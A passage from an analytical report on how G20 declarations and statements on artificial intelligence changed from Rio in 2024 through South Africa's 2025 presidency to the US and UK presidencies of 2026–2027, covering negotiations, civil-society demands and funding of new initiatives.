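| Uses to promote | Sustainable Development Goals | Education, health and women's empowerment |
| Work | No mention | Consultation with workers and future guidelines |

The wording on regulation used a softer verb, but leaders now wanted to limit risks rather than only take them into account. They recognised the UN's role in AI cooperation "alongside other existing fora", without putting it in charge.

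The Rio text kept the emphasis on trust and added concern for developing countries. Leaders repeated the New Delhi list of safeguards, added data governance, and changed "responsible" AI development to "safe, secure, and trustworthy". The AI paragraphs include capacity building but omit computing power, open-source technology and technology transfer, which makes them less specific on development than the ministers' text from Maceió. The leaders' text in Osaka was also less detailed on development than the ministers'.

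The UN had already moved in the same direction. According to Raina and Batra's summary of its March resolution, the General Assembly emphasised sharing AI's benefits with developing countries through capacity building, funding and other assistance. In a July resolution, it called for closing the gap in AI capabilities and suggested technology transfer and shared laboratories. G20 ministers acknowledged both resolutions by name in Maceió. Part of the G20's apparently new priority in 2024 was therefore support for positions its members had just taken at the UN.

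Leaders acknowledged that AI could create opportunities for workers but also threaten their rights and well-being. They encouraged companies to consult workers when introducing it. They also welcomed the labour ministers' decision to establish guidelines, which had not yet been written. The ministers wanted these to focus on preventing algorithmic discrimination and bias. In paragraph 79, leaders looked ahead to more work by the DEWG and to discussions in an AI task force or similar initiative under South Africa's presidency.

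Leaders also used the declaration to call for discussion of AI's effects on copyright holders, adopt much of the Maceió language on disinformation, and promise to work with digital platforms on transparency and responsibility. Wu and Kaur (2025) assessed this last promise in the *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, as the digital commitment among 13 selected from 174. It scored +0.57, or 79%, compared with the G20 Research Group's average of 70% for all 13. The African Union, now assessed as a member, received 0.

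Full marks required strong action in meetings with both platforms and other stakeholders. Attending with no evidence of a contribution counted as moderate action, so this test was stricter than the one for New Delhi. The assessment did not cover Rio's AI promises, so Rio has no AI score to compare with New Delhi's 100%.

### The São Luís Declaration

The engagement groups for civil society (C20), trade unions (L20), think tanks (T20) and women (W20) wanted firmer commitments. Their *São Luís Declaration* is named after the Brazilian city where the DEWG met in June 2024. The groundwork took place at a think-tank event there, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *G20 Engagement Groups Issue Joint Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The groups announced the text on 10 September and planned to deliver it to the working group in Maceió. The ministers' officials had reached consensus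 by the following day, which left almost no time to influence the ministers, but the leaders' summit was still two months away.

| What the four groups wanted | What leaders adopted in Rio |
|---|---|
| A scientific panel on AI, based in a Global South country | A role for the UN in AI cooperation, but no panel |
| Public funding through development aid to help developing countries take part | Support for capacity building, but no AI funding |
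| Mandatory human rights and impact assessments for high-risk AI, open to public scrutiny | Human rights and transparency as matters that governments must address |
| Collective bargaining and shorter hours without a pay cut | Encouragement for companies to consult workers on new technology |
| Reform of intellectual property rules, including on trade secrets | Respect for intellectual property and discussion of AI's effects on copyright |
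| Attention to AI's energy and water use | No mention in the AI paragraphs |

Leaders shared many of the groups' concerns but adopted few of their specific demands. The groups argued that trade secrets stifle innovation and make AI systems harder to explain, whereas leaders put more emphasis on protecting existing intellectual property rights. The Rio declaration mentions collective bargaining in a general paragraph on workers' rights but does not make it a condition for using AI.

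In *The role of social participation in the inclusion of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Brazilian presidency's website, Blanchet (2024) gives the engagement groups more credit. He argues that they directly influenced the passages on ethics and social dialogue, and that leaders incorporated proposals for workplace guidelines. Some influence is plausible, especially from the unions, but the article overstates what leaders agreed. It presents social dialogue and collective negotiation as necessary for introducing AI at work, while leaders only encouraged companies to consult. It also lists a Mercosur declaration on AI and human rights among the guiding texts, although the leaders' declaration does not mention it. Labour ministers decided on the workplace guidelines in July, before the São Luís Declaration came out, so any union influence on that decision must have come through earlier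 discussions.

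## 2025 and after: South Africa

South Africa took up the Rio declaration's idea of an AI task force and set up a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development.

### A task force alongside the working group

The Digital Economy Working Group kept AI as one of its four priorities, even though the Task Force also worked on it. The two bodies sometimes met together. In *Second meeting of the Digital Economy Working Group*, South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, welcomed delegates from both to Gqeberha. According to Research ICT Africa's *Minister Malatsi sets bold digital agenda at G20 Working Group meeting* (2025), he also said that the Task Force would lead to an AI for Africa Conference in September.

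The ministerial meetings took place a day apart in Cape Town. The G20's *Digital Economy Working Group* (2025) chair's statement, dated 29 September, takes up the Maceió argument about inequality and adds practical tools, including a UNESCO toolkit on reducing AI-related inequalities and guidelines on access to data for researchers and small firms. The statement also seeks cooperation on computing facilities and on ways to audit AI systems in use. It encourages efforts to reduce AI's environmental impact, which the engagement groups had raised in 2024 but the Rio AI paragraphs had left out.

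The Task Force's text of 30 September is the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025) chair's statement. It includes the working group's statement as an annex and covers five additional themes:

- **Data governance:** Access to varied, good-quality data is a condition for fair AI, and so are consent and compensation for rights holders. The Task Force's discussions encouraged technology companies to contribute to national AI projects, including in places where they profit from local data.
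- **The public sector:** Governments should adopt safe AI to improve services, and civil servants need digital skills as well as knowledge of their own field.
- **Research:** International cooperation should build local capabilities through computing infrastructure, datasets, training and funding partnerships.
- **Local languages:** AI needs good datasets in indigenous and local languages, with respect for local ownership and fair pay.
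- **Deepfakes:** Generative AI can produce convincing fakes cheaply. A workshop considered how to detect them, how AI companies and platforms could label them, and how to teach people to recognise them.

Some of the Task Force's text repeats the working group's statement. The passage on deepfakes is nearly identical, except that the working group's version of 29 September mentions "the G20 members" who attended the workshop, which the Task Force changed to "some G20 members" a day later. The Task Force's clearest additions were the themes of public services and research, and two new initiatives, one for Africa and one offering policy advice.

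Its knowledge partners included UNESCO, the OECD, the ITU, the International Labour Organization, the African Development Bank and Research ICT Africa, a policy research institute. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, praised the Task Force for addressing priorities that developing G20 members had championed. It also thought the work echoed a statement on AI governance by the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies including Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

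### Why ministers had no declaration

South Africa had wanted a ministerial declaration. Research ICT Africa's *Building camels, not horses* (2025) gives the most detailed account of what went wrong. The institute had helped the presidency prepare the text, so it was close to the talks but not neutral.

Officials went through the working group's draft paragraph by paragraph from 22 to 25 September. The United States did not attend in person, but in a virtual statement at the start it disagreed with substantial parts of the text, saw little value in negotiating it line by line, and recommended a chair's statement in South Africa's name alone. The officials present continued and had all accepted a text by the end. At the ministerial meeting on 29 September, the American representative "effectively vetoed" that text, in the institute's words, and South Africa issued it as a chair's statement.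 The institute's account doesn't identify the passages to which the United States objected.

The published statement fits this account. Its list of annexes still contains what looks like a negotiator's comment, "[EU: Mismatch of Annexes from para 39]", and the text switches between "the meeting recognised" and "we recognise", as if someone had hurriedly turned a declaration into a statement. The Task Force's statement switches in the same way, so it may also have begun as a draft declaration. But Research ICT Africa describes only the working group's negotiations, and it is less clear who, if anyone, objected to the Task Force's text.

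The working group's statement is better evidence of what governments agreed than most chair's statements, because the delegations present had accepted the text it was based on. In Cape Town the United States objected to the digital text itself, whereas the dispute in Bali had been about how to describe a war.

Seeking consensus also weakened the text. According to Research ICT Africa, the first draft contained more ambitious language on marginalised communities, human rights and the representation of the Global South, but negotiators diluted much of it and tended to reuse wording from earlier presidencies. When the text became a chair's statement after all, South Africa had no opportunity to restore the stronger language.

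The statement keeps Japan's phrase "data free flow with trust" and links it to the development of AI. Japan's Digital Agency highlighted the phrase in its report on the meeting. South Africa had refused to join the Osaka Track in 2019, but it evidently accepted the phrase in a text of its own.

Other G20 ministers did reach agreement that year. According to the G20 Research Group, development ministers adopted several documents by consensus in July, although Argentina reserved its position on parts of them. Ramburuth and colleagues report that the United States took part in the trade working group, which produced a ministerial communiqué.

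### What leaders agreed in Johannesburg

The G20 leaders' declaration of November 2025 has a four-paragraph section on AI, data governance and innovation. Leaders welcomed the Task Force's work, reaffirmed the G20 AI Principles and recalled the New Delhi and Rio declarations. They also repeated the list of safeguards from Rio. The main changes are omissions and a new paragraph on Africa.

| Subject | Rio AI paragraphs, 2024 | Johannesburg AI section, 2025 |
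|---|---|---|
| Reference texts | G20 AI Principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | G20 AI Principles |
| Regulation | A pro-innovation approach that limits risks | One item in the list of safeguards |
| Subject of further discussions | International governance for AI | Unlocking AI's potential, sharing its benefits and mitigating risks |
| Developing countries | Cooperation and capacity building | Computing power, skills, data and infrastructure for Africa |
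| Generative AI | Opportunities and challenges | No mention |
| Work | Consultation with workers and future guidelines | No mention |

The most important change in the Johannesburg declaration is the omission of "international governance for AI", which had pointed, however vaguely, towards common rules or institutions in the New Delhi and Rio declarations. Leaders still wanted more discussion in which both developed and developing countries were heard, and they still recognised a role for the UN. They also recalled the two earlier declarations, but this only partly makes up for the omission because they recalled them for their commitments to harness the potential of AI.

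The omission of "pro-innovation" is harder to interpret. It could mean that leaders were less enthusiastic about light regulation, but they put no other approach in its place. Ramburuth and colleagues describe broad disagreements over markets and intellectual property but do not connect them to any of the missing phrases.

They do criticise the AI section for dropping language from Rio on the digital divide and the inclusion of workers. The guidelines on AI at work, which labour ministers decided in 2024 to establish, appear in neither the leaders' AI section nor the two Cape Town statements, even though the International Labour Organization was one of the Task Force's partners. Labour officials may have continued the work elsewhere.

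Ramburuth and colleagues also complain that the phrase "alongside other relevant existing fora" weakens the UN's role. The criticism is fair, but the phrase is hardly a step backwards, since the Rio declaration had the same qualification without the word "relevant".

### Two initiatives without a budget

The G20 leaders used stronger wording than the Task Force for one new initiative and weaker wording for the other. In Cape Town, the Task Force had "acknowledged" the AI for Africa Initiative, while in Johannesburg the leaders said they "welcome the launch" of it. The Task Force had "welcomed" UNESCO's Technology Policy Assistance Facility (TPAF), but the leaders said they "note the establishment" of it. The assessment by Ramburuth and colleagues mentions both initiatives but gives no reason for either change.

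The leaders used a stronger verb for AI for Africa but made a weaker promise on computing power. The Task Force's text says "We will promote access to computing power in African countries", while the leaders only "encourage the promotion of access". Mentioning computing power at all was still a gain for developing countries, because the AI paragraphs in Rio had left it out.

The African Union and the South African presidency developed AI for Africa, a voluntary platform on which the G20 and the African Union can cooperate with each other and with companies, researchers and other groups. Leaders listed computing power, talent and training, representative datasets, and infrastructure as its building blocks. They also wanted Africa to develop "sovereign AI capabilities" through long-term partnerships, with investment that creates lasting value on the continent.

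Money and technical help are supposed to come from "voluntary contributions". The G20 leaders' AI section names no contributor and sets no amount, deadline or number of processors. It also doesn't say who will run the platform or how an African government would apply for help. The business engagement group has a separate $100 million fund, which leaders did not agree to in their AI section, although some reports treat it as part of the leaders' plans.

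In the next section of the declaration, leaders commended South Africa for strengthening the Compact with Africa, a programme to attract private investment, including through a World Bank fund with several donors. Ramburuth and colleagues put the initial commitment from Germany and its partners at €10 million, which is small for a whole continent. Even so, the Compact has a fund, an administrator and a first contribution, none of which leaders specified for AI for Africa.

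TPAF has a narrower purpose. UNESCO set it up to help governments write AI policies using research and other countries' experience, and it does not provide computing power. The Task Force had said TPAF could support policies that "respect human rights" and serve the public interest, but the leaders' description leaves out both aims.

It is also unclear who pays for TPAF. UNESCO runs it, and the G20 working group had called on knowledge partners to advance AI capacity building "within their respective mandates and resources". That suggests funding from existing budgets more than new money from governments, although the sentence doesn't refer to TPAF specifically.

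In their May 2026 assessment, Ramburuth and colleagues credited South Africa with setting up both initiatives but reported no new computing facilities, training places or finished national policies. They called the AI outcome "institutionally cautious and operationally weak". It is not clear whether either initiative had delivered anything by the end of the year, and the lack of targets makes this hard to judge.

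### A declaration without the United States

The dispute from Cape Town resumed at the leaders' summit on 22 and 23 November. The United States told South Africa not to issue a joint declaration and to call any text only a "chair's statement", according to OPB's *G20 summit closes in South Africa after U.S. absence* (2025). South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, had said before the summit that "we will not be bullied", and this time South Africa did not give in to the US demands.

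According to ISS Today's *On paper, it was Africa's G20*, Ramaphosa had leaders adopt the declaration at the start of the summit instead of the end, before Argentina could reject it. Argentina was the main obstacle left after Donald Trump announced that no American official would attend, partly on the basis of false claims that South Africa was massacring white Afrikaners. Nobody objected when the declaration was adopted, and Argentina rejected it afterwards. Ramburuth and colleagues add that the final sherpa meetings had needed an extra 23 hours of negotiation.

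Procedure probably explains part of the contrast with Cape Town. An American representative took part in the September meeting and could object, but the United States boycotted the November summit and so gave up its best chance to block the text.

The declaration had consensus in the sense that no leader or delegate in the room objected to it. But not every member agreed to it, since the United States had rejected the idea of a joint text in advance and Argentina dissociated itself from this one.

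For AI, the American absence was a serious weakness, since the United States is home to many of the leading AI companies. Argentina's dissent was less clearly about AI. ISS Today reports that Argentina tried to block agreement on gender equality and the Sustainable Development Goals, among other subjects. Much of the AI section repeated wording that the American government had accepted in Rio a year earlier, so the American refusal had more to do with the meeting, its hosts and a change of government than with objections to particular sentences on AI.

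South Africa defended the declaration as "more than words" and a concrete collective commitment, in remarks quoted in Brasil de Fato's *G20 concludes 2025 summit with unified commitments on climate action* (2025). That is hard to accept for the AI section, which promises to promote cooperation and discussion but, on Africa, mostly encourages others to act. Ramburuth and colleagues quote the law professor Danny Bradlow, who described the whole declaration as "almost totally devoid of commitments" for which states can be held accountable.

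Outside observers disagreed about how much had changed. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* described an important shift in how governments approached AI, away from geopolitical competition and towards development and digital equity. It is right about development, but its title goes too far, because leaders had just dropped the words "international governance for AI". ISS Today considered the summit a triumph for Africa on paper but doubted that its priorities would survive the American G20 presidency.

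### The United States in 2026 and Britain in 2027

Those doubts proved reasonable. After the Johannesburg summit, Trump said he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit. His administration then announced that its G20 presidency would focus on fewer regulatory burdens, secure energy supply chains and new technologies. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the United States had hollowed out the G20's agenda.

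AI remained on the G20 agenda. Before a ministerial meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September, a White House official said that the United States would ask members not to create new institutions to govern AI. Canada planned to argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk joined by video.

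The resulting G20 (2026) ministerial statement introduces the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies. They call on governments to invest in research and remove delays, help new technologies reach the market, and encourage adoption by using existing rules for each sector where appropriate. Under the principles, new regulation should address only problems that existing rules cannot. Ministers also called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while allowing for international discussions. This wording reflects the American position but does not explicitly rule out a new international body.

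Ministers "acknowledge" the G20 AI Principles, a weaker verb than the "reaffirm" leaders used in Johannesburg. The G20 text still refers repeatedly to "secure and trustworthy" AI, but Africa no longer appears. It mentions developing countries mainly in a sentence on help with intellectual property rules, and describes computing power as something governments need for their own public services. The statement opens with "We, Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", which closely resembles the wording South Africa had used to get round the American absence.

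Finance ministers met in Asheville on 31 August and 1 September and supported investment in AI while calling for responsible innovation and financial stability, according to CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards*. As of 5 December 2026, the leaders had not yet issued their text, and the Miami summit was due on 14 and 15 December. Ceballos (2026) reported in *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* that local experts thought AI could be a major topic.

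Britain, which holds the 2027 presidency, wants a different discussion. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 22 September 2026 that the prime minister hoped to negotiate a global AI agreement and was presenting Britain as an honest broker. The next day, the Cabinet Office announced in *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) that the summit would take place on 27 and 28 November 2027.

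Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). His proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026).

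The immediate reason was a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. In the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the prime minister quotes the institute's warning that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. The institute also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

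The 2019 principles already include human oversight, safety and accountability. Incident reporting and independent checks would go further, because other governments could see whether a country was carrying them out. They would be hard to reconcile with the American preference for national control. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on Politico's coverage, lists American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles.
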